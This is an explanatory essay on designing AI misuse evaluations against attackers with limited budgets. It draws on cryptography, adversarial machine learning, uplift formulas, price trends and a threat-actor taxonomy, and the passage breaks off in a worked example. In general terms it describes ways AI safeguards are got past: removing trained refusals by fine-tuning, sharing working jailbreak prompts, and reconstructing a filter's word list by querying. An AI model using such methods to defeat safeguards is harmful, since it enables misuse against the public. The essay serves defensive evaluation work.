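# Evaluating AI misuse against attackers with limited resources

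## What a misuse evaluation tests, and against whom

A misuse evaluation tests how much harm someone could do with an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Developers run these evaluations on their own models, and government institutes and outside researchers run them too. A typical evaluation checks whether a model can help a person break into a computer network or make a dangerous virus. The result depends on the attacker, because attackers differ in what they know, what they can pay for and how they access the model. Evaluators therefore have to describe an attacker before they can interpret a result.

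One result from biology shows the difficulty. It appears in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. Non-experts tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one compared with those who had only the internet. (Odds are not chances. If one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about one in three with the model.)

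A novice working alone now has a document they probably could not have written, but still lacks the materials, equipment and practice. CSIS also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants that found no significant effect of AI on completing a multistage task, though it tested models from mid-2025 and does not settle the question for later ones. A criminal group with money might rent a laboratory and hire a technician. The same model matters much more to such a group if what it lacked was a sound protocol. A state with a weapons programme already employs people who write protocols. The model may save them some time, but the figure of 4.7 does not apply to them.

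### The model and its safeguards

A language model consists of weights, the numbers that a developer sets by training the model on large amounts of text. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Most users have only API access, which means they send requests to the developer's service through an application programming interface (API) and receive answers, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

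People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further, at far lower cost than training it from scratch. Developers fine-tune models to refuse harmful requests, but someone else who has the weights can remove those refusals with more fine-tuning. Trained refusals are one of a model's safeguards, or measures against misuse. Other safeguards, such as filters on requests and answers, account monitoring, and bans, are not part of the weights.

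If a model's safeguards make it refuse a question about explosives, the evaluator does not learn what it could have answered. Developers can avoid this by testing a helpful-only model, a version that does not refuse. Even that version may do badly without good elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or fine-tuning to bring out a model's full capability. An evaluator who does too little of it can mistake a dangerous model for a harmless one. Repeated attempts also use inference compute, the computation spent on running a model rather than training it. An attacker would have to pay for that too, so the right amount of elicitation depends on which attacker the evaluator has in mind.

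What the evaluator usually wants to know is uplift. For an attacker *a* and some measure of success *S*, such as the chance of finishing a task,

uplift(*a*) = *S*(*a* with the model) − *S*(*a* without the model).

Both terms depend on *a*. A state programme may score high on both, which leaves little uplift. A novice may score near zero on both if they can't do the laboratory work with or without the model. CSIS compares what each actor already has to a partly built ladder, to which the model adds some rungs. It wants evaluators to state the harmful outcome, the actor and what that actor already has, the bottleneck the model eases, and the physical constraints that remain.

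Developers compare such results with capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which they have said they will add safeguards. A threshold of "significant uplift" has no definite meaning unless the developer specifies who receives the uplift.

### Threat models and the three routes to a model

In security engineering, a threat model is a stated set of assumptions about an attacker, the person or group also called a threat actor. A threat model for misuse needs four parts: the attacker's goal, their access to the AI model, their knowledge of the model and its safeguards, and their resources, which include money, compute, time and skill. A bounded attacker has a stated limit on those resources, while an unlimited attacker has whatever the attack needs.

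*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives an older, shorter list: goals, knowledge and capabilities. For AI misuse, it helps to divide capabilities into access and resources, because an attacker can have one without the other. A thief with one rented computer may hold a model's complete weights but be unable to afford much further training. An intelligence service using an ordinary paid account has plenty of money but very limited access to the model.

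The threat model determines most of the test's design. Suppose the attacker wants to defraud pensioners by email, has one paid account, has read everything public about the developer's filters, and can spend $500 and two weekends. The evaluator then leaves the safeguards on, may use published tricks for getting past them, and stops when the money or the time runs out. If the attacker has a copy of the model's weights instead of a paid account, the evaluator has to run a different test, because the developer's filters and account bans no longer apply.

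| Route | What the attacker holds | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| API access | An account; the model's answers | Refusals, filters, monitoring, bans, the price of each request |
| Stolen weights | A full copy of a model that the developer meant to keep | The theft itself; trained refusals until someone removes them; the cost of hardware and fine-tuning |
| Open weights | A full copy, downloaded freely | As for stolen weights, without the theft |

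### Where the bounded attacker comes from

The idea of limiting the attacker comes from cryptography. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the American mathematician Claude Shannon asked how well a cipher holds against an enemy with "unlimited time and manpower" and, separately, how much work it takes to break, which he proposed to measure in man-hours. He considered a cipher's practical secrecy good if the work required stopped the enemy from breaking the cipher or delayed them until the message was out of date.

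The one-time pad is secure even against an attacker with unlimited computation. The sender combines the message with a random key of the same length and uses that key only once. Every possible message of that length then corresponds to some key, so an eavesdropper who tries all the keys gets a list of all possible messages and no reason to prefer any of them. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, considered the pad impractical for most applications because it requires so much key.

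Their own paper, which proposed public-key cryptography, settled for a weaker promise. They called a system "unconditionally secure" if it resists any amount of computation, and "computationally secure" if unlimited computation would break it but the cost is out of reach. Modern cryptography mostly offers the second kind of security. A cipher with 128-bit keys has 2^128 of them, about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tries 10^18 keys a second would need

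3.4 × 10^38 ÷ 10^18 = 3.4 × 10^20 seconds, or about 10^13 years,

to try them all. A press article, *Contrary to popular superstition, AES 128 is just fine*, gives a figure of about 9 billion years for all the world's bitcoin mining capacity as of 2026. That is roughly a thousand times faster and makes no practical difference.

Calculations like this cover only an attacker who tries keys one by one. Shannon illustrated this with a simple cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another. It has 26! keys, and he estimated that a device testing one every microsecond would need some 3 × 10^12 years. But counting how often each letter occurs in a 200-letter message removes about 12 of the 26 decimal digits of uncertainty about the key. He wrote that a cipher's designer must be sure that "no method whatever" breaks the system easily. An evaluator who limits an attacker's resources has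 the same duty, and must look for the attack that needs the fewest resources within that limit.

Caps also go out of date. DES, an American encryption standard from the 1970s, had 56-bit keys. A $150,000 computer in 1978 could test about 2,500 keys a second, so finding the right one would have taken roughly half a million years. At 10^18 keys a second, the search takes less than a twentieth of a second.

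Cryptographers limit what the attacker can compute but assume the attacker knows a lot. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The first requires a cipher to be unbreakable in practice, if not mathematically. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, requires the system to stay secure even if the enemy obtains it, so that only the key has to stay secret. Shannon also assumed that the enemy knows the system, and called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe". He also thought it realistic in the long run, since the enemy eventually finds out how the system works. In their toughest test, Diffie and Hellman also let the attacker choose any number of messages and see each one encrypted.

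For an AI model, the principle means assuming that the attacker knows which safeguards the developer uses and how they work, even if the threat model limits the attacker to $500. Carlini and colleagues let the defender keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A password meets both conditions, but a filter's list of forbidden words fails the second if an attacker can reconstruct it with a few hundred requests.

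Misuse evaluations have less margin for error than cryptography. A cryptographer can misjudge the attacker's budget by a factor of a thousand and still be right about whether a cipher is secure. Attacks on AI models can cost anything from tens of dollars to millions, amounts that real people and organisations spend, so an error of that size can reverse an evaluation's conclusion. AI models also have no counterpart to the one-time pad, which is secure even against unlimited computing power. An attacker with unlimited resources could train an equivalent model from scratch without the safeguards, which is one reason evaluators set limits.

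### Adversarial machine learning and GPT-3

Machine-learning researchers also argued about what makes an attacker realistic, starting with attacks on image models. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to make a model err. In the best-known demonstrations, researchers changed a picture so slightly that people saw no difference, but the model mislabelled it. Dozens of papers then proposed defences, and nearly all assumed that the attacker receives a random picture and may change it by no more than a small amount ε.

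Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, called these "toy games". The papers often warned that a subtly altered stop sign could make a self-driving car crash. Gilmer and colleagues replied that an attacker could more easily knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. They looked for a real system where an attacker would need to make an undetectable change, and found no compelling case. They asked for an "explicit and realistic" account of the attacker's options, and for threat models in which neither side has a practical move that always wins.

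Carlini and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote that paper, had a different reason for wanting threat models. They argued that without one, a claim about a defence is either impossible to disprove or trivial to disprove, since an attacker with no constraints could simply tamper with the model's weights. They also viewed the ε rule more favourably. They conceded that it matches real threats poorly, but argued that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. A model that withstands tiny changes, however, may still fail against realistic attackers.

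When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it ranked threat actors by skill and resources, from low- and mid-skilled people who might build a malicious product to "advanced persistent threats", which are skilled, well-funded groups with long-term agendas, some of them state-sponsored. To assess the lower end, OpenAI monitored forums where people discuss disinformation, malware and fraud. It found a good deal of discussion after the release of GPT-2 in 2019, less experimentation, and no successful deployments since. Groups at the upper end don't discuss their operations openly, so OpenAI asked professional threat analysts, who had seen no discernible change. OpenAI concluded that the threat from low- and mid-skilled actors was not immediate, but that more reliable models could change this. These findings showed what attackers were doing with earlier models, but did not measure what they could do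 with GPT-3. Six years later, CSIS describes models that find and exploit software vulnerabilities faster than teams of human experts.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) drew attention to the money and effort that attacks require. The title refers to a calculation, common in research attacks, that finds the small changes to an input which most mislead a model. The paper reported that real attackers use simple tactics instead. A 2026 paper on network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, still cites it for the absence of any concrete evidence to the contrary in that field. When presenting the work in 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues counted 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Three of those papers gave a cost in dollars,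 and none counted human effort.

Researchers mostly counted queries to the model, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but were the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. An attacker in a hurry might well prefer the third-placed team's method.

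The two groups disagree about how much knowledge to assume an attacker has. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing against an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Part of the disagreement can be resolved by specifying the purpose of the test. A filter that stops the uninformed majority reduces harm, but its success against them is not evidence that it would stop someone who has read how to get round it. Attackers of a public chatbot do not stay uninformed for long, because one skilled person can post a working prompt for everyone else. This favours the stricter view of Carlini and colleagues.

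*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about who could access their models and data, and compared their answers with the assumptions made in research. Mostly, people could either query a model and see its outputs or not access it at all. Published attacks often assumed more queries and more control over the training data than these companies allowed, so research was "often too generous with the attacker". The survey did not seek out people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT, so its numbers apply only loosely to language models.

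Terminology has since become somewhat more consistent. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) separates an attacker's knowledge and access from the computational effort an attack takes. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, treats as a basic rule that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model, and warns against comparing them directly across threat models. For example, two models are not equally safe just because one fails in 5% of attempts by a person typing into a chat window and the other fails in 5% of attempts by a team that has its weights.

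## Why evaluators limit the attacker's resources, and the objections

The uplift formula can also take the attacker's budget, *B*, as its variable:

U(*B*) = P_with(*B*) − P_without(*B*),

where P_with and P_without are the attacker's chances of success with and without the model. *B* is in dollars here, but the formula works equally well for compute, hours or staff.

The numbers below are invented. They describe one attack and two models that might help with it.

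| Budget | Chance without a model | With a strong model | Uplift | With a weak model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 5% | 4 points | 2% | 1 point |
| $1 million | 20% | 55% | 35 points | 25% | 5 points |
| No limit | 95% | 95% | 0 | 95% | 0 |

Suppose the evaluator can use either of two tests. Under an absolute test, a model fails if an attacker using it succeeds more than half the time. Under an uplift test, a model fails if it raises the attacker's chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. With a budget of $1 million, the strong model fails both tests and the weak one passes both, as the evaluator would want. With $1,000, both models pass both tests. With no limit, both models fail the absolute test and pass the uplift test, so neither test distinguishes the strong model from the weak one.

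An attacker with unlimited resources can train an equivalent model, so its chance of success without the evaluated model (P_without) equals its chance with it (P_with). A model that raises a criminal group's chance of success from 20% to 55% would therefore pass an uplift test that assumes an unlimited attacker. An absolute test, which considers only P_with, would fail even a pocket calculator, because the attacker succeeds 95% of the time while owning one.

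The two chances start to converge at sums that some organisations do spend. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, puts the initial training of a model at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Older models cost less. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, estimated that the computation for Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at the rental prices of early 2024. Even a rich government gains from an existing model if it needs a result next month, because it can't train its own by then.

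Uplift concerns one attacker. Kapoor and colleagues considered the broader question of marginal risk, which is the additional risk to society from open-weight models compared with what already exists, such as web search or closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps). To estimate marginal risk from uplift, an evaluator also has to know how many attackers there are, how much harm each success does, and how well society can defend itself. With the invented numbers above, if 5,000 people with $1,000 each try the attack, the strong model adds 5,000 × 0.04 = 200 successes. If 20 groups with $1 million each try it, the model adds 20 × 0.35 = 7. The smaller uplift matters more in this example, unless the richer groups do far more damage per success.

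Kapoor and colleagues divided the analysis into six steps. The analyst names the threat, including the likely attackers and their resources, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open-weight models. The analyst then presents the evidence that these models add risk, assesses how easy it is to defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, covering different kinds of misuse, against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that those six studies could not show an increase in risk on their own, but not that the studies were wrong.

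Comparing each model only with the one before it can also hide a risk. Suppose each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by 4 percentage points. No model exceeds a 10-point limit on the increase, yet after five releases the attacker's chance has risen by 20 points. Evaluators can guard against this by also comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a given year.

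### What a stated limit makes possible

There are four main claims for limiting the attacker's resources: it lets evaluators interpret the results, it lets them tell models apart, it lets developers put safeguards where they matter, and it lets outsiders check the assumption about the attacker. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

A high score on a hacking test isn't enough to establish how much risk a model adds. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, wrote 100 prompts asking for small technical favours an attacker might want, such as help debugging a script, and tested them on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models complied with 90% to 99% of the prompts and answered correctly 33% to 55% of the time. Despite these scores, Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as only moderate, because this kind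 of help mostly saved time for people who already had technical knowledge. It didn't enable complete novices to carry out an attack or anyone to attack on a much larger scale.

That rating applies to models that are now old, so it can't be assumed to hold for current ones. The reasoning behind it still holds, but it supports specifying who the attacker is more than capping their spending. Neither Lukošiūtė and Swanda nor Kapoor and colleagues tested a model against an attacker with a fixed sum of money.

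Limits on spending are more obviously useful when evaluators compare models. Every test has a limit, whether or not the evaluator states it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) stated its limits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its July 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, with at most 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. The models also attacked a simulated company network in a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.6, but on the network it only got as far as the older Opus 4.5.

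However, runs with the same token limit can differ widely in price. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost roughly $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. For the price of one Claude run, an attacker could run V4-Pro about 71 times. V4-Pro made less progress per run, and AISI did not report whether 71 runs would make up for that. How the models rank may therefore depend on whether the evaluator limits tokens or dollars.

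Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a similar problem in benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending on each run. They recommend that evaluators publish what their tests cost.

Most safeguards make an attack more expensive without making it impossible. Suppose a filter raises the cost of extracting a harmful answer from $50 to $5,000. It stops an attacker who has $1,000, but an evaluator who assumes an attacker with unlimited resources would have to give the filter no credit, because that attacker could pay the $5,000.

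Knowing the attacker also helps developers decide which obstacle to protect. Language models can write fluent phishing emails, and researchers have put a lot of work into measuring this ability. But Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out that the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group that counts phishing attacks recorded a sudden drop that spring and attributed it to the closure of a service that gave away web domains. If so, free domains probably mattered more to phishers than good prose, and a filter to stop models writing phishing emails would have protected the wrong obstacle. Lukošiūtė and Swanda allow for other explanations, including slow adoption of language models.

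CSIS concludes that safeguards should target whichever barrier AI is weakening. Its examples include restricting access to the models best at hacking and having DNA-synthesis companies check their customers and the sequences they order.

Outsiders can check a stated budget, but not an unlimited one, against prices, incident reports and court cases. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite a 2024 analysis by the evaluation group METR, in which AI did tasks for about one-thirtieth of the cost of human labour when both could do them. A critic can use such a figure to ask whether an attacker assumed to have $1,000 can now buy work that used to cost $30,000.

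Attackers' behaviour is harder to check than prices. A developer can monitor accounts on its own service, but it can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own machines. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expected more attackers to switch to such models as the models caught up, which would leave evaluators relying on independent security analysts for evidence.

### Objections to particular limits

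Attackers may get more out of a model than evaluators do. A test of an AI agent uses one arrangement of prompts and tools, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda warn that a determined attacker might build a better one. AISI acknowledges that it probably underestimates the open-weight models slightly in its comparison, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

The usual reply is that the limit applies to the attacker, not the evaluator. An evaluator can spend $200,000 looking for the best method and then estimate what someone else would need to find and use it. If a competent person could find it in a weekend and run it for $800, it belongs in the test of an attacker with a $1,000 budget. This approach is only as good as the evaluator's search, and evaluators often have weeks to search before a release, while attackers can keep searching for as long as the model is in use.

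An attacker may also pay very little for a method because somebody else has already paid to develop it. If an expert spends *F* on the method, *n* people use it, and each use costs *c*, the average cost per person is

*F*/*n* + *c*.

If 10,000 people share a method that cost $1 million to develop, it costs each of them $100 plus *c*. The novices pay less if the expert gives it away. Rescorla reports that people already share uncensored versions of popular open-weight models widely, so a novice who wants a model without refusals doesn't need to know how to remove them.

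Evaluators can account for public work by leaving it out of the attacker's resource limit and giving the novice in the test everything a real novice could download that day. They still have to guess what people will share later. If the model is behind an API, the developer can respond when a working prompt starts to circulate. The developer can't do that for copies of an open-weight model, so an evaluator should assume much more sharing when the developer plans to release the weights.

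Some attackers are states, and a test with a $1,000 budget doesn't measure what they could do. States may gain a good deal from AI. CSIS cites a 2025 paper in which David Allison and Stephen Herzog argue that AI could help states that already have nuclear scientists and industry overcome some of their remaining technical difficulties. CSIS also describes a study, published in August 2026, in which researchers used AI to design genomes for viruses that kill bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. The project needed expert researchers, specially fine-tuned models and a laboratory, so tools like these would help a well-equipped programme more than a novice.

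Even a state has a budget, deadlines and a finite number of experts. An evaluator can specify these limits and run a separate test with them, as CSIS recommends for each kind of attacker.

Developers can do less about evaluation results for state attackers. Rescorla argues that it isn't practical to stop well-funded attackers from using AI, because open-weight models are already good enough for many of their purposes. At best, a developer's safeguards force such attackers to supply their own hardware and accept slightly worse performance. He would put the effort into limiting the damage, for instance by restricting access to the materials for chemical and biological weapons.

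A developer who wants to release a model also has an incentive to assume a weak attacker. In the invented example, the strong model passes when the attacker has $1,000 and fails when the attacker has $1 million, so a company that reported only the $1,000 result would mislead its readers. Critics have the opposite incentive, since they can make almost any model look dangerous by assuming a rich enough attacker.

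Published scales make this harder to get away with. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes one that describes attackers by six attributes. One attribute, prior knowledge, has five levels, from knowing nothing about the field to being an innovative authority on it. A developer who uses such a scale has to say which levels the test covered, so readers can see which ones it left out. The scale doesn't determine which levels a test should cover, though. Developers could also publish results at several budgets and the lowest budget at which the model would fail. Readers who think the developer assumed too small a budget could then look up the result for a larger one.

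Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss a more basic objection, that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous. On this view, evaluators should test capabilities broadly, without guessing who will use them, and treat the results as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that any framework for assessing risk will miss things, but reply that researchers can't build defences against everything and have to set priorities. The two approaches are compatible, because an evaluator can use broad tests to decide which capabilities deserve attention, then specify an attacker to work out how much each one matters.

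Misjudging the attacker does more harm when the developer releases the weights. Kapoor and colleagues note that a developer can stop further downloads but can't revoke the copies that people already have, and AISI calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". Rescorla adds that attackers may learn to strip the safeguards from a model that once seemed safe. In 2026, Z.ai was delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights while it completed safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. An evaluator who advises on such a release has to consider attackers over the next few years, as well as those at the time of release.

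### When the limit goes out of date

The hardest objection to answer is that evaluations age. An evaluator can choose a sensible budget, test the model well, and still be wrong two years later. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open-weight models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection, the search for security flaws in software. They stated that this assumed no dramatic change in the balance between attackers and defenders as models improved. Their judgement may well have been right at the time, but in October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* included a report that GLM-5.3 had turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. The attacks worked on six releases and cost roughly $1,000 each.

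Falling prices are one cause. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Their benchmarks covered science questions, mathematics and software engineering, so applying the figure to an attack is only an illustration. Suppose an attack costs $1 million today and the evaluator is concerned about attackers with $50,000. The cost has to fall by a factor of 20. If it falls by a factor of *r* each year, that takes

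*t* = ln(20) ÷ ln(*r*) years,

which is about 1.9 years for *r* = 5 and 1.3 years for *r* = 10.

The range could easily be wider. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their scores on GPQA-Diamond, prices fell by a factor of 1.7 a year in the lowest group and 31 in the highest.

| Yearly fall in price | Time for a $1 million attack to reach $50,000 |
|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 5.6 years |
| 5 times | 1.9 years |
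| 10 times | 1.3 years |
| 31 times | 0.9 years |

AISI's hacking tests also show how unevenly costs can fall. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as V4-Pro, which came out five months later and cost $0.28. But Opus 4.6 cost only about 2.5 times as much as GLM-5.2, which came out four months later.

Two things slow this process down. An attacker usually has to pay for more than computation, and rent, wages and equipment don't get 5 to 10 times cheaper every year. If $30,000 of the $1 million goes on such things, the cost of computation has to fall from $970,000 to $20,000 before an attacker with $50,000 can afford the attack, which takes 1.7 to 2.4 years. If the other costs exceed $50,000, cheaper computation never brings the attack within that budget. The newest capabilities also tend to be expensive at first. Gundlach and colleagues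 found that the cost of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even as any given level of performance became cheaper. An attacker with little money gets cheap access to what the best models could do a year or two ago, but may not be able to afford much use of the best current ones.

Some attackers also have to wait for a model without effective safeguards. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. If the attacker can use only open-weight models, and the price starts to fall only when a comparable one comes out, the delay grows from 1.3 to 1.9 years to about 1.6 to 2.2 years. This is probably an overestimate, because open-weight models are often cheaper from release, as AISI's prices show.

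Estimates of the lag vary. Epoch AI measured about three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap has widened slightly since then. For hacking, AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and Epoch AI put it at 6 to 7 months in October. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the true lag is eight months, the attack comes within reach after roughly 2.0 to 2.5 years instead of 1.6 to 2.2, but the timing depends much more on how fast the price falls.

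Evaluators can respond by setting a retest date and adding a safety margin, which means testing with more money than the attacker has. If prices fall by a factor of *r* each year and the next test is *T* years away, the margin has to be at least a factor of *r*^*T*. For an attacker with $50,000 and a retest after six months, that factor is 2.2 to 3.2 at the central rates, so the evaluator should test at about $110,000 to $160,000. With a yearly retest, the range is $250,000 to $500,000. The evaluator might then double the figure in case real attackers are better at elicitation, though the factor of two would be a guess.

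A margin in the test budget allows for the same computation becoming cheaper, but not for a new model that can do things the old one couldn't at any plausible cost. AISI reports that two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen since it began testing in 2023. Testing an earlier model with three times the budget might not have revealed these jumps. Evaluators therefore also need to retest after events such as the release of a new model, a large price cut or the publication of a better attack method. CSIS recommends that government agencies buying these systems require recurring evaluations, and reassessment after material changes in a model's performance, but it doesn't specify an interval or a margin.

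Retesting is most useful when the developer can act on the result. If a model behind an API turns out to be dangerous when used by an attacker with $50,000, the developer can add filters, restrict access or withdraw the model. If the weights are already public or stolen, the developer can only use a bad result to warn the people who have to defend against the model's misuse.

The margin for an open-weight release would therefore have to last for as long as people might misuse the model. If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, they fall by a factor of 3,125 to 100,000 over five years. A test for the $50,000 attacker would then need a budget of between $156 million and $5 billion, which is enough to train a model from scratch, and at that point neither the absolute test nor the uplift test works. Nineteen months of price data is too little to support a five-year forecast. Better open-weight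 models will probably have replaced this one long before then, and the uplift it gives over them will be small. A more workable approach is to estimate how long the model will remain among the best that anyone can download, set the margin for that period, and publish the estimate with the result.

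## Describing an attacker precisely enough to test against

A budget only partly describes an attacker. Two people with $50,000 may differ in whether they can program, whether they have worked in a laboratory, and whether they have a week or a year. AI developers often use labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, so two evaluators can design very different tests from the same label.

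*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes a replacement for these labels. James Zhang wrote it as a master's capstone project at Tsinghua University in June 2026 and posted it online in August. It is mainly for developers of open-weight models. The taxonomy has six attributes, each with four or five tiers. An evaluator chooses one tier for each attribute and writes the result as a list, such as [S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4].

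| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S) | Writes prompts in existing interfaces | Runs and controls their own copy of a model | Builds tools and workflows around models | Changes a model's weights | Makes breakthroughs in what AI can do |
| Prior domain knowledge (P) | None that is relevant | Knows the concepts, can follow a protocol | Has some specific expertise, can plan | Does the work and solves problems alone | Has mastered the field and innovates |
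| Organisational capacity (C) | One to four people who share all the work | About 4 to 12 people, informal leader | 12 to 30 people with defined roles | 30 to 100 people under central command | 100 or more, with lasting institutional knowledge |
| Operational infrastructure (I) | Whatever the public can buy or download | Restricted resources that someone else controls | Purpose-built resources of their own | Large facilities they can sustain | (no fifth tier) |
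| Financial capacity (F) | Under $1,000 | $1,000 to $50,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | $1 million to $10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon (T) | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

Technical sophistication here means skill with AI. Skill at hacking or biology counts as domain knowledge, so a leading virologist who has only typed questions into a chatbot is S1 and P5. The tiers for domain knowledge draw on studies of weapons programmes, which found that scientists depended on tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people learn by doing and can't fully write down. Someone at P3 can plan an experiment, and someone at P4 can also work out why it failed.

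The tiers for organisation come mostly from a study of 254 cases in a database of terrorism from 1970 to 2007. Each tier adds one feature to the tier below: a leader, then separate roles, then central command, then knowledge that survives when members leave.

Infrastructure and money are separate attributes because infrastructure is what the attacker already controls, while money determines what else they could get. A doctoral student with no savings may work every day in a well-equipped laboratory. That student is at I2 rather than I3 because the university can withdraw access.

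Zhang wants developers to fill in all six attributes before they run a test, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. A developer then can't pick a weaker attacker after seeing the results. An evaluator who is unsure can give a range, such as T1 to T3.

### Evidence for the money and time limits

Zhang based the money tiers on what past attackers spent, adjusted to 2026 dollars. The main source for the low end is *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe*, a 2015 study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI). It examined forty plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 and estimated that three quarters cost less than $10,000. Zhang estimates that nearly all of them cost less than $50,000. The study also found that cells increasingly funded plots themselves through legal activities and received less support from organised terrorist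 groups.

Evidence for larger sums comes only from scattered cases. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000, near the top of the third tier. The ransomware group Conti, which Zhang places in the fourth tier, spent about $6 million in a year on salaries, tools and services. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, spent about $69 million on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin. Zhang calls the top tier preliminary because such operations are rare and their finances are hard to reconstruct.

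These figures show what attackers spent, but the attribute is supposed to measure what they could have spent. A cell that spent $8,000 may have had ten times as much. The European plots also predate modern language models, so they are better evidence of how much money such groups raise than of what an AI-assisted attack would cost.

The tiers are also wide. If an attack's only cost is computation, falling prices could move it from the top of the third tier to the bottom within two years, so an attacker profile needs a date and, ideally, an exact budget.

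Zhang uses one source on terrorism and one on hacking to estimate how much time attackers take. The American Terrorism Study covers 1,360 cases from 1980 to 2016, of which 272 had usable information on timing. About 5% of those involved less than a day of planning, and a quarter took no more than 20 days. Half took longer than 95 days, and a quarter took longer than 285. (Zhang gives the interquartile range, the middle half of cases, as 20 to 95 days, but the quartiles imply 20 to 285.) A test that gives a would-be terrorist one week therefore leaves out most of the plots in this data.

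The figures for hacking come from the security company Mandiant, which measures dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends in a network before someone detects them. The median in 2025 was 14 days. About 42% of intruders went undetected for a week or less, 20% for 8 to 30 days, 27% for one to six months, and 12% for longer.

Zhang acknowledges that the two sources measure different things. The terrorism data cover preparation for an attack, while dwell time starts once the intruder is inside. Dwell time also depends on the defender, since a company that detects intruders quickly shortens it, however patient they are. So dwell time can't show how many hackers would complete an attack, including the preparation, within a week. The tiers below a week partly reflect an expectation that AI will speed attacks up.

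### Two example attackers

Zhang works through two profiles. One is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology who works alone, has access to a shared university laboratory and has pursued the goal for several months. The researcher has little money and minimal AI experience beyond consumer products. The profile is [S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4].

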